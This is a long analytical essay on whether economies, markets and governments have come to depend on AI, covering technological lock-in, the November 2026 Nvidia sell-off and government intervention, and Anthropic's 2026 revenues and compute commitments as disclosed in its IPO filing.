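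Historians usually identify momentum after they know what happened, which makes the theory hard to test. In 1973 American nuclear power had all four of Hughes's sources of momentum: trained engineers, huge sites, specialised factories and a powerful federal agency. The Atomic Energy Commission expected around 1,000 reactors by 2000, but the country had 104. Concluding that the industry never had as much momentum as it seemed to would make the theory fit any outcome. Hughes added to the problem by declining to define momentum except through examples. Shields suggests assessing a system's net momentum, its goals and the forces acting on it at a given date. That would be an improvement, but without agreed measurements it would still depend heavily on judgement.

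Arthur warns that people tend to attribute a locked-in technology's dominance to its superiority, when a few early accidents may have decided it. He suggests that steam cars might have matched petrol cars if engineers had developed them as thoroughly.

This objection also applies to AI. Describing AI as an independent force that drives history goes against how most scholars understand technological change, according to *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026). But the article also quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who point out that influential people's belief in such a force has real consequences. For example, investors who think AI progress is unstoppable will finance it, which makes it look unstoppable until enough of them change their minds.

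### Essential systems can still be short of money

Even when an economy depends on a technology, its upkeep may be underfunded. The American Society of Civil Engineers gave US infrastructure a C in its 2025 report card, the best overall grade since it began grading in 1998, but still estimated that planned spending over ten years would fall $3.7 trillion short of what was needed. Civil engineers benefit from construction, so that estimate deserves some caution, but the Environmental Protection Agency estimated in its own 2023 survey that drinking water systems alone, which are among the most essential infrastructure, needed $625 billion over 20 years.

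A city can underfund its water pipes for a long time without anyone noticing. If pipes last 80 years, the city should replace 1.25 per cent of them each year. If it replaces only 0.5 per cent, it will take 200 years to replace the whole network. But water will come out of the taps as usual for decades, and the officials who kept bills low will have left office before the leaks become serious.

Voters do notice sudden failures. In August 2007 a motorway bridge in Minneapolis collapsed and killed 13 people. Within seven months, Minnesota's legislature had overridden the governor's veto to raise the state's petrol tax for the first time in two decades. Legislators acted as though neglect had caused the collapse, but investigators later traced it mainly to undersized steel plates in the original design, so better maintenance might not have prevented it.

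Rail is an example of how lock-in itself can lead to underfunding. Arthur suggests that if roads and railways both get cheaper per ton as they carry more freight, whichever falls behind may be chronically underfunded and need periodic subsidies to stay reasonably efficient.

For AI, slow neglect would be even harder to see. Users would complain if a model went offline and might eventually notice that its knowledge was out of date, but they would not miss a more capable model that nobody had built.

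### Whether being essential caps profits

Becoming essential could also reduce the money available to improve a technology, even as it benefits users. Once people can't do without the technology, they want it to be cheap, and governments come under pressure to control its price. Customers demand common standards so that they can switch suppliers, and other companies look for substitutes. Suppose a company has sales of $100 million and operating costs of $60 million, leaving $40 million for research and profit. If a regulator cuts its price by 20 per cent and it sells the same amount, the $40 million falls to $20 million.

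American railways are the best evidence for this view. In 1906 Congress gave a federal commission the power to set maximum rates, and in 1911 the commission refused large increases, just as the railways wanted capital to expand. The historian Albro Martin blamed those decisions for decades of underinvestment, though lorries and badly designed road policy also did damage later. After Congress largely deregulated rail freight in 1980, productivity rose quickly and average rates fell by more than 40 per cent after inflation. Looser control also left the railways with more money to invest.

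Price control does not always stop a technology from improving. American electric utilities kept improving their generators for decades under regulated prices. AT&T, the regulated telephone monopoly, used income from its customers to support Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947. A regulator that lets a company recover research costs can sustain improvement better than a competitive market that eliminates the company's profit margins. The cap on profits is a serious risk, but how serious depends on what regulators allow and how easily customers can switch.

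Semiconductors are the strongest counterexample. They have been essential to modern economies for decades, the industry uses many common standards, and buyers push hard for lower prices. Yet transistor counts rose from 2,300 in an Intel processor in 1971 to 208 billion in an Nvidia AI processor announced in 2024, doubling about every two years. Customers kept buying new chips because each generation let them do things the last one could not, and those sales helped fund the next generation.

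The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the pace of that progress took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chipmakers competed throughout, and governments often supported them for military reasons. Semiconductors show that an essential technology can keep improving for a very long time, but users had to want better chips enough to pay the rising cost of research.

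The chip shortage of 2021 showed that the most essential chips may not be the ones that improve. Carmakers left millions of vehicles unbuilt, largely because they couldn't get cheap chips made with older processes. Manufacturers had invested little in those processes because advanced chips for phones and data centres were more profitable. Yet the buyers of advanced chips could often have managed with the previous generation. AI might divide in the same way, with hospitals and banks relying on older models while customers who could do without the newest models pay for their development.

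## How far users, markets and governments depend on AI today

By late 2026 investors and politicians seemed to depend on AI more than most of its users did. In November, falling AI shares pulled down the whole US stock market, but this did not stop anyone from using an AI system. That month President Trump also pressed the chipmaker Nvidia to take back the chief executive it had just lost.

### A test of whether AI is load-bearing

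To tell whether a technology is load-bearing, one can ask what would stop if the service disappeared, how long users would need to replace it, and what the replacement would cost. As a rough sum,

loss = (value of the stopped work per day × days without a replacement) + cost of switching + extra running cost of the replacement.

Suppose an insurer's AI system does $60,000 worth of claims handling a day. If its supplier closes and the insurer needs five days to connect a rival's model, it loses $300,000 of work, plus perhaps $50,000 in engineers' time. If every AI model disappeared at once, the insurer would have to hire and train people. If that took 90 days, it would lose $5.4 million of work, and the new staff might then cost more than the model did. But if the insurer still had its current model and only next year's better one never arrived, it could still process every claim and would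 lose only the savings it had hoped for.

This insurer depends a little on its supplier, a great deal on current models, and hardly at all on better future ones.

Air travel is an example of an industry that scores high on the test. On 13 November 2026 a nationwide ground stop kept US flights from taking off, and officials suggested that a contractor to the aviation regulator may have been at fault, according to Associated Press' *Stocks tumble on Wall Street as Nvidia leads another sell-off*. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines had no other system ready, and Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights over several days.

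ChatGPT's outage on 10 June 2025 lasted more than ten hours but did far less damage, because most users could wait or use a rival chatbot. But short outages are a weak test of dependence. People have no time to adapt, which exaggerates the damage, but they can also put work off until the service returns, which hides how badly they would cope with a permanent loss.

### Many users, few hours

In Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, 88 per cent of the organisations surveyed said they had used AI in at least one business function during 2025, according to an opinion article in The National. But in the US Census Bureau's survey, only roughly one firm in five reported using AI in 2026.

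Both estimates can be right. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each, while surveys of "organisations" tend to reach larger companies. If one company with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine with five employees each do not, then 10 per cent of firms use AI, but 96 per cent of workers are employed by a firm that does.

Neither survey measures how much the work depends on AI. The share of working hours spent using it is a better guide. Research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, which The National also cites, found that generative AI use took up 5.7 per cent of working hours by August 2025, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week, averaged across all workers. If the work done in each of those hours would take an hour and a half without AI, losing AI would add about 2.9 per cent to the average worker's load, or seven working days a year. Employers would notice,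 but most could cope. Use has probably grown since then, so the loss in late 2026 would be larger.

Averages also understate how much the heaviest users would lose without AI. According to The National, OpenAI's research on business customers found that these users apply AI to far more kinds of task than the median employee and report much larger benefits. Three-quarters of the workers surveyed said AI let them do things they could not do before. Those tasks might stop altogether if AI disappeared, because the same workers could not do them by hand. The figure may be too high, since OpenAI sells the product and the workers were judging themselves.

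Companies would depend more deeply on AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, than on chatbots, because a company that hands over a whole process may lose the staff who knew how to run it. The AI Index found that use of agents was still below 10 per cent in almost every business function.

### What happened when people lost access

Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. To measure the ban's effect, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub in a 2023 paper. The Italians' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for tools that bypass internet blocks rose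 at the same time, which suggests that many programmers regained access to ChatGPT.

A later version of the study, with more than 36,000 programmers, gave a less dramatic result. Without ChatGPT, experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The well-known finding that output halved is therefore not safe to quote. The ban is also dated evidence, because ChatGPT was only four months old and few firms had built anything around it.

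Programmers have clearly become more attached to AI. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in which experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI on code they knew well. The tools in that trial are long out of date, though The National still cites the result as evidence that companies are failing to benefit. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that many developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing some of their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they were holding back some tasks for this reason. Being unwilling to work without AI is weaker evidence of dependence than being unable to, but it is what one would expect to see early on if software development were coming to depend on AI.

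Other cases concern a single supplier. Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, was unavailable for about 18 days during a suspension in 2026, but rival companies' models remained on the market. The clearest order to a large organisation to replace a model came in February 2026, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over the company's limits on military use. The defence department was to have six months to switch. Anthropic went to court, so nobody has timed a replacement, and six months is only officials' guess at how long one would take. The department's agreement to switch, and the time it was given, suggest that it could do without the model but could not replace it overnight.

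Nobody has ever withdrawn all AI models from an economy at once, so the test is conclusive only about individual suppliers. Customers can replace a supplier, which takes days for a chatbot and perhaps months for a military system. How badly they would miss AI as a whole must still be inferred, mostly from their hours of use and habits.

### Whether diffusion takes decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, much as electricity did. If they are right, most users will remain only lightly dependent on AI for a long time.

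Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed and mostly sympathetic account of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, lists the four stages they think each advance goes through. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms adopt the products, and finally organisations, laws and habits change to make good use of them. The last two stages are slow for reasons that better models do not remove. Much of an employer's knowledge is in its workers' heads, where no model can train on it. Mistakes in medicine or transport can cause serious harm, so users wait for a track record. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, made by the health-software company Epic. It did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

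They also doubt the common belief that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. Forty per cent of American adults had used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20 per cent for personal computers after three years. But people could use a chatbot for free, whereas computers were expensive, and the adults who had tried AI by August 2024 used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

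A year later the share had risen to 5.7 per cent, which fits either view. If the earlier share was 3.5 per cent, the top of its range, it grew by 2.2 percentage points, or 63 per cent, in that year. AI would be used in half of all working hours in about 20 years if the share kept rising by 2.2 points a year, but in under five if it kept growing by 63 per cent a year. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and two early readings are not enough to tell how fast the middle phase will be.

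Other evidence is also mixed. The low use of agents supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI adoption is slow. So does The National's observation that companies still have to connect models to their own data, redesign jobs and decide who answers for mistakes. But programmers took up AI within a few years, probably because they can test its work immediately and don't need permission to change how they write code. Second Thoughts used Waymo's absence from freeways to illustrate how slowly field trials go, but Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in three American regions in November 2025. Because that came after about two decades of development, it is weak evidence against slow adoption.

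Second Thoughts sets out critics' objections to the view that AI adoption will be slow. AI may adapt to existing jobs, whereas jobs had to be changed to suit earlier machines. Bold firms may also adopt AI first and drive cautious ones out of business. Both are plausible, but neither had happened widely outside software by 2026.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that progress in many fields has to wait for feedback from real use, so developers cannot get far ahead of their customers. This part of their argument has held up less well. The National describes companies changing at a "glacial pace" while AI developers push ahead. If that gap is real, it suggests that adoption is slow but is not holding the frontier back. Developers have evidently found enough to learn from code, mathematics and other work that they can check without customers.

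The gap matters for a slowdown because it leaves users with a large backlog of work. An article in The National argues that even if frontier development paused tomorrow, companies would have years of useful work to do with the models they already own. This seems right for most companies, just as factories took four decades to reorganise around the electric motor. The article also predicts that slower frontier development would not stall the AI economy on which the stock market relies. That is much less certain, because share prices depend on what investors expect.

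### The economy's dependence on AI spending

The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4 per cent of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92 per cent of its growth. This widely cited figure may overstate how much the investment boom added to growth. Imported equipment does not add to domestic output, so a company that spends $100 billion on data centres, including $60 billion on imported equipment, adds only $40 billion. Furman also pointed out that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, so other industries would have grown more. Still, few other parts of the American economy were growing much.

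Share prices depended on AI even more. Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan, estimated that AI-related companies had produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and September 2025. The index tracks about 500 large American companies, and many people's pension savings follow it. AI shares also drove the index's gains in 2026, according to *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and Nasdaq composite goes negative for the year* in The New Indian Express.

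Those gains depended on very few buyers. In the quarter to July 2025, two customers accounted for 39 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia also invests in AI companies that then use the money to buy its chips, a practice that critics call circular financing. If it invests $10 billion in a developer that spends all of it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion of sales before any user has paid for anything. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the company is financing genuine demand, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Shares Skyrocket 31% After Trump Takes Credit*. He may be right, but if that demand does not appear, Nvidia will lose both its investment and its customer.

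Small changes in expectations have large effects on shares like these. A simple formula values a company at

this year's profit ÷ (discount rate − expected growth rate),

where the discount rate is the return that investors demand. With a discount rate of 8 per cent and expected growth of 5 per cent, the company is worth about 33 times its profit. If investors come to expect growth of 4 per cent, it is worth 25 times its profit. A quarter of its value has gone, although nobody has cancelled an order.

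### The sell-off of November 2026

American shares reached a record on 6 October 2026, then fell as problems built up over several weeks. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes the November drop to circular financing, a leadership crisis at Nvidia, and strong midterm gains for Democrats, which investors feared would lead to limits on data centres. Interest rates were also rising. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November amid a scandal that raised questions about national security and how the company's chips were reaching China.

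| Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | −1.9% | −2.5% | −4.1% |
| 20 November | −3.7% | −5.3% | −13.8% |
| 23 November | +4.7% | +6.5% | +31.5% |
| 1 December | +0.8% | +1.3% | +2.8% |

By the close on 20 November, the S&P 500 had fallen for seven trading days in a row and was more than 10 per cent below its record. It had lost 8.6 per cent in a week, and the Nasdaq, which includes more technology companies, had lost 10 per cent, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026). An index of semiconductor companies had been up 106.6 per cent for the year in mid-June but was now up only 18.7 per cent, a fall of about 43 per cent from its June level. The main Japanese and South Korean indexes also fell by more than 5 per cent each.

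Nvidia's business boomed throughout the AI selloff. It reported its quarterly results on 17 November, and one fund manager quoted in The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff* said they might be among the greatest in corporate history. He and others had hoped that Anthropic's initial public offering on 19 November would calm the market. Anthropic's shares rose 17 per cent on the first day and fell 8.5 per cent on the second. Customers were buying as many chips as ever, but investors had changed their view of how long that would last.

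Spending on AI did not visibly fall in the weeks that followed. The Business Times reports that on 1 December a data-centre company signed a $7.2 billion lease with a developer of frontier models, Amazon was seeking to raise $13 billion, and Nvidia's finance chief said its growth plans were intact. The S&P 500 closed that day at 7,404, within 13 points of its level on 16 November. But three weeks is far too short to judge, because American carriers took three years to halve their investment after the telecom crash.

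### Why the government stepped in

Trump first responded to Huang's resignation by praising him and recommending Tim Cook, formerly of Apple, as his successor. Business Standard reports that Trump began to press for Huang's return as the markets worsened. Nvidia's board had already turned down Huang's offer to come back, but it reversed its decision on 23 November after senior officials told it that they saw no national-security problem. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said afterwards in an interview quoted in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026).

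Nvidia's shares then had their biggest one-day rise in 23 years, which added nearly $1 trillion to the company's value. Assuming the S&P 500 companies were worth roughly $60 trillion in total, Nvidia accounted for about a third of the index's rise that day. Chipmakers and firms that rent out Nvidia's hardware contributed to the rest. Investors may have been glad to have Huang back, or they may have concluded that the president would not let the AI boom fail. Either explanation is consistent with the rise in prices.

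Nvidia's shares fell 5.9 per cent on 24 November, wiping out $233 billion in market value, and by early the next morning they had lost more than half of their gain from the rally, according to figures in IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. The wider market recovered most of that morning's losses by the close. On 1 December Nvidia was still about 34 per cent below its October record. Trump told reporters that day, "We stopped a market collapse with our actions on Nvidia" (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Trump Says He "Stopped A Market Collapse"*). The index did recover, but nobody can know how far it would have fallen without those actions.

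A president has good reason to worry about a fall of that size. Suppose American households lose $5 trillion of share wealth and spend three cents less a year for every dollar lost. Their spending would drop by $150 billion a year, or about half a per cent of national output. AI companies would also find it harder to raise money for data centres, so construction and equipment orders would fall. Officials can therefore want AI spending to continue because the economy depends on that spending, even if every office could manage with last year's models or with none.

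Apollo's contractors depended on NASA's money in the same way, but they were a few hundred thousand people asking the government for more of it. Anyone with a pension may now have a stake in Nvidia, and investors fund AI development, so a politician can side with these shareholders without spending public money.

Trump had other motives, so his behaviour alone cannot prove this mechanism. He is close to Huang, has reported millions of dollars in Nvidia investments, and describes AI as a struggle for supremacy between great powers. When asked whether the stock market had influenced him, he said, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term." The timing is better evidence than his answer, because he changed his recommendation as prices fell. Business Standard notes that he had also softened his tariffs when investors became alarmed.

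According to the minutes of the Federal Reserve's October meeting, nearly all of its 19 officials mentioned what might happen if AI investments disappointed. In the Fed's latest survey of market participants, AI was by far the most cited threat to financial stability.

### A possible state shareholding

Trump told the New York Post on 24 November that he had considered a government stake in Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late". A week later, the news site Semafor quoted unnamed senior White House officials as saying that people should take the idea seriously. Nobody had proposed it to Nvidia, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, and it was unclear how it would work.

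The precedent is the chipmaker Intel, in which the government took a 9.9 per cent stake for $8.9 billion in August 2025, using grants it had already promised but not paid. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* describes the holding as passive, with no seat on the board. According to board papers from a shareholder lawsuit, quoted in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026), a government lawyer warned Intel against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and Intel's finance chief was advised that refusing would have consequences.

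Nvidia has no such grants to convert, and a stake in it would be far more expensive. At a value of $4 trillion, 9.9 per cent would cost $396 billion, more than the entire Apollo programme in today's money. The government might demand shares for less, or for nothing, in return for favours. Either way, it would gain a direct financial interest in high chip sales. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that investors would start to follow political backing rather than commercial prospects.

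A federal stake would also make the AI industry less self-sustaining by giving it a sponsor with its own motives. Washington can encourage and reassure private investors, but it could not easily replace them. Business Standard cites estimates that companies and investors could put as much as $10.3 trillion into AI between 2025 and 2032. That averages $1.3 trillion a year, or around 18 per cent of all federal spending. NASA's share peaked at 4.4 per cent.

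### Opposition to data centres, and the investigations

Voters, by contrast, elected candidates at both federal and state level who wanted to slow the construction of data centres in the midterm elections of November 2026, The New Indian Express reports. The opposition crosses party lines. Amy Kremer, a former leader of the conservative Tea Party movement, chairs Humans First, which has called for limits on data centres. She condemned Huang's return as a favour to Wall Street.

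Residents object to data centres mainly because of electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of land. These problems fall on people who live nearby, while the benefits go to shareholders everywhere. Local or state officials usually decide whether a company may build. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. Only $18 billion of the first total was blocked rather than delayed, and companies can sometimes build elsewhere. Still, a president who can pressure a company's board into changing its mind has much less power over hundreds of county councils.

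A shortage of data centres would affect customers as well as frontier development. Developers use much of the same hardware to serve customers and to train new models, so they would have to choose between the two. A company with many dependent customers would risk losing them if it put training first.

The investigations in Congress are a weaker restraint than they look. Senators from both parties attacked Huang at a hearing on 3 December, and The Korea Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators* (2026) reports that he said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the committee authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary in case he failed to appear on 17 December. But the senators were complaining that Nvidia had helped a rival. The hearing's title began "Protecting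 America's AI Advantage", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, accused Nvidia of endangering "America's lead in the AI race", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Politicians who think this way might punish Nvidia severely and still want frontier development to go faster.

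The government also took actions that hurt AI shares in November 2026, when its other aims sometimes took priority over protecting AI spending. In the same fortnight as Trump's campaign for Huang, his administration tightened the rules on foreign access to advanced chips, barred one of Nvidia's customers from buying them, and proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners. With inflation at 3.8 per cent, the Federal Reserve was widely expected to raise interest rates in December.

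### What each kind of dependence protects

Users who depend on current AI models protect the upkeep of those models, because they would keep paying to run them through a crash, much as telephone and internet customers kept bankrupt carriers in business. In late 2026 this protection looked strong in software and weak in most other work. Dependence on a particular supplier protects only that supplier, and only for the days or months it takes users to switch.

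The market's dependence on AI creates pressure to keep investing, and the government's dependence mostly follows from the market's. Both need spending that keeps profits and share prices up, and a data centre that serves existing models to paying customers would do that as well as one that trains a new model. If frontier development stopped but chip sales held, a president who cared only about the stock market would have little reason to object. But investors may not believe the sales would hold. As long as they expect future growth to come from better models, an official who wants to protect share prices has to protect frontier development too.

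Developers, their investors, and officials who fear China all protect frontier development because they expect something from models that do not exist yet. Their support is much less secure than a customer's need for a service that already works. Nvidia's share price fell by almost half from its highest point of the past year to its lowest, on 20 November, while its sales were still growing fast.

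## Whether AI revenue can pay for frontier development

In the first half of 2026, customers paid Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, $16.29 billion. After paying to run the models for those customers and to sell to them, Anthropic had $10.7 billion left. That covered about 94 per cent of its other business spending, including research and training. In the second quarter alone, the amount left covered all such spending. But Anthropic has promised to pay for far more computing power than it uses today. To afford that without new investors, it would have to roughly double its revenue again.

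### The accounting test

A developer's customers pay for its frontier development if

revenue − cost of serving − cost of selling ≥ research + training + new capacity.

If the left side is smaller, shareholders, lenders or suppliers have to make up the difference.

*Revenue* is what customers pay to use the models during a period, excluding money from investors. The *cost of serving* is mostly the compute that answers customers' requests. The *cost of selling* includes advertising, sales staff, and the cut cloud companies take when they resell a model. *Research* and *training* include researchers' pay and the compute for experiments and training runs. *New capacity* is compute for future models and customers. A developer that buys chips pays for this capacity up front, while one that rents them usually pays once the machines are running.

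A developer's revenue can cover its current development but not its planned expansion. Suppose a developer has revenue of $100 million and spends $20 million on serving its models and $20 million on selling them, leaving $60 million. If research and training cost $50 million, revenue covers the current level of development with $10 million left over. If the developer also wants $30 million of new capacity, it needs $20 million in outside funding.

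The answer also depends on which revenue figure is used. Companies often quote a *run rate*, which estimates annual revenue from a recent month. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds 12 times its monthly subscription fees, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Because the company is growing so fast, the result is much higher than its actual revenue in any year.

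| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | 4.6 |
| Revenue from January to September 2026 | 33.2 |
| Second quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | 46.2 |
| Third quarter of 2026, multiplied by four | 67.8 |
| Run rate at the end of October 2026 | about 81 |

The 2025 figure comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and the October run rate from Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*.

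Anthropic's operating result, which compares revenue with the cost of running the business, is a much better guide to whether revenue can pay for frontier development than its most widely reported loss, $80.7 billion in six months. About $72.4 billion of that loss came from notes and similar instruments that investors can exchange for shares. These became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

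### Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026

Anthropic published its finances for the first time in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The table uses the filing's figures as reported by Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), except for the cost of selling, which comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

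| January to June 2026 | $ billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.29 | Filing |
| Serving paying customers | −2.38 | Filing |
| Sales, marketing and partners' fees | −3.2 | Filing |
| Left for everything else | 10.7 | Calculated from the above |
| Research, training, administration and other costs | −11.4 | Calculated from the operating loss |
| Operating loss | −0.69 | Filing |

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute, including $2.38 billion for serving, according to the filing. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the rest went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and at most $0.64 billion went to free public access.

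In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Its operating loss fell from $2.14 billion to $0.69 billion, and in the second quarter of 2026 it made its first operating profit, of $974 million. Some of its costs, such as shares given to staff, use no cash. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calculates that the business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it used in the first half of 2026.

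The 85-cent figure depends partly on how Anthropic divides a shared pool of computers between serving and research, and Anthropic does not disclose its method. If a quarter of the compute that Tom's Hardware attributes to training and research actually served customers, serving would have cost about $3.9 billion and Anthropic would have kept 76 cents of each dollar. That would still be a large margin, and the operating loss would be the same because total spending would not change.

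Timing is a more serious problem. Anthropic orders much of its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, and demand grew so fast that the company earned much more from machines it had already booked. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Samuel Insull cut the cost of electricity in much the same way, by selling more power from the same plant. But Anthropic says its customers already want more compute than it has, so further growth requires more machines.

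Expensive compute contributed to Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, even though revenue rose to $16.96 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. If the short-term compute had cost 20 per cent less, Anthropic would have made a small profit. Revenue per dollar of compute fell to about $1.72.

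Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) quotes a software executive's calculation that about 4 per cent more revenue, or 7 per cent less spending on compute, would have eliminated the loss. Customers came very close to paying for the training Anthropic did in 2026, though Ed Zitron may still be right that it cannot cover the training costs it projects.

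### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals by stated amount will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. It spread the cost of each deal evenly over its term, except for the SpaceXAI deal, where it used the full monthly rate. The yearly figures below follow the same method.

| Supplier | Amount and term | $ billion a year | Can Anthropic leave early? |
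|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | 37 | Yes, with 90 days' notice after early 2027 |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion, five-year leases | 32 | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion, to July 2033 | 16 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion, to April 2036 | 11 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | 7 | Only after a breach, or for capacity not delivered |

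The SpaceXAI deal is the largest yearly cost and the easiest to cancel. Without it, the average falls from $103 billion a year to $66 billion. The actual cost could also be higher than $103 billion, because that figure leaves out interest on the Broadcom leases and several smaller deals.

News reports gave very different totals for Anthropic's commitments because they counted different contracts.

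| Total ($ billion) | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 266 | Minimum purchases at the end of June, without equipment leases |
| 637 | Seven named contracts, including the upper limits of some |
| 782–807 | Those seven, an AMD deal, and estimated later payments for Google-designed chips |
| 895 | All purchases and leases with set amounts, including some signed after September |
| 901 | The same measure in the filing of 10 November |

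The $637 billion total comes from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) and covers seven contracts, the five above and two with the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. Adding about $20 billion for AMD's chips and $125–150 billion for more Google-designed chips gives the range that Tom's Hardware reports. The Indian Express (2026) cites a New York Times tally with the same upper figure, $807 billion, and cautions that Anthropic may not spend all of it because some payments depend on how much capacity suppliers deliver.

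Anthropic left its own total blank in October, then gave $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion eight days later. National Law Review points out that the November total omits another $150–175 billion of possible payments under agreements without fixed amounts. Because some payments continue until 2045, the amounts due each year are a better guide to whether Anthropic can pay than the largest totals.

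### The revenue those contracts require

Compute is only one of the costs that revenue must cover. The revenue Anthropic would need in order to break even is

(compute + other costs) ÷ (1 − selling costs as a share of revenue).

Selling costs were about 20 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026. Other costs, excluding compute and the donation charges, ran at roughly $10 billion a year. The table assumes that both figures stay the same and that Anthropic buys no compute beyond the amount shown.

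| Compute bill | $ billion a year | Revenue needed ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Payments due in the year to September 2027 | 71 | 101 |
| Five largest deals, on average | 103 | 141 |
| Average from October 2027 to the end of 2030 | 116 | 158 |

The last row uses the payment schedule in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). Of the $895.4 billion, $447.5 billion is due by the end of 2030. That includes $69.8 billion in the first year and $377.7 billion over the following three and a quarter years, or about $116 billion a year.

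The results are sensitive to the assumptions. If other costs doubled to $20 billion, the five largest deals would require $154 billion of revenue instead of $141 billion. If more customers bought directly from Anthropic and selling costs fell to 10 per cent of revenue, $126 billion would be enough.

Tom's Hardware compared its $103 billion with Anthropic's second-quarter revenue pace of about $46 billion a year, and on that basis Anthropic would need to triple its revenue to break even. By October, Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion. From there, it would need to raise revenue by about 74 per cent to break even on the same deals, and nearly double it to break even on the average bill for 2027 to 2030. If Anthropic had until the middle of that period, growth of about 30 per cent a year would be enough, and its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

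Growth of 30 per cent a year is still a lot for a company this size. Observer reports a survey-based estimate by Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic investor, that Anthropic already receives 55 per cent of what American businesses spend on language models through direct software connections. If that market stopped growing, winning every customer would not quite double Anthropic's sales in it. Most of the growth therefore has to come from customers using AI more.

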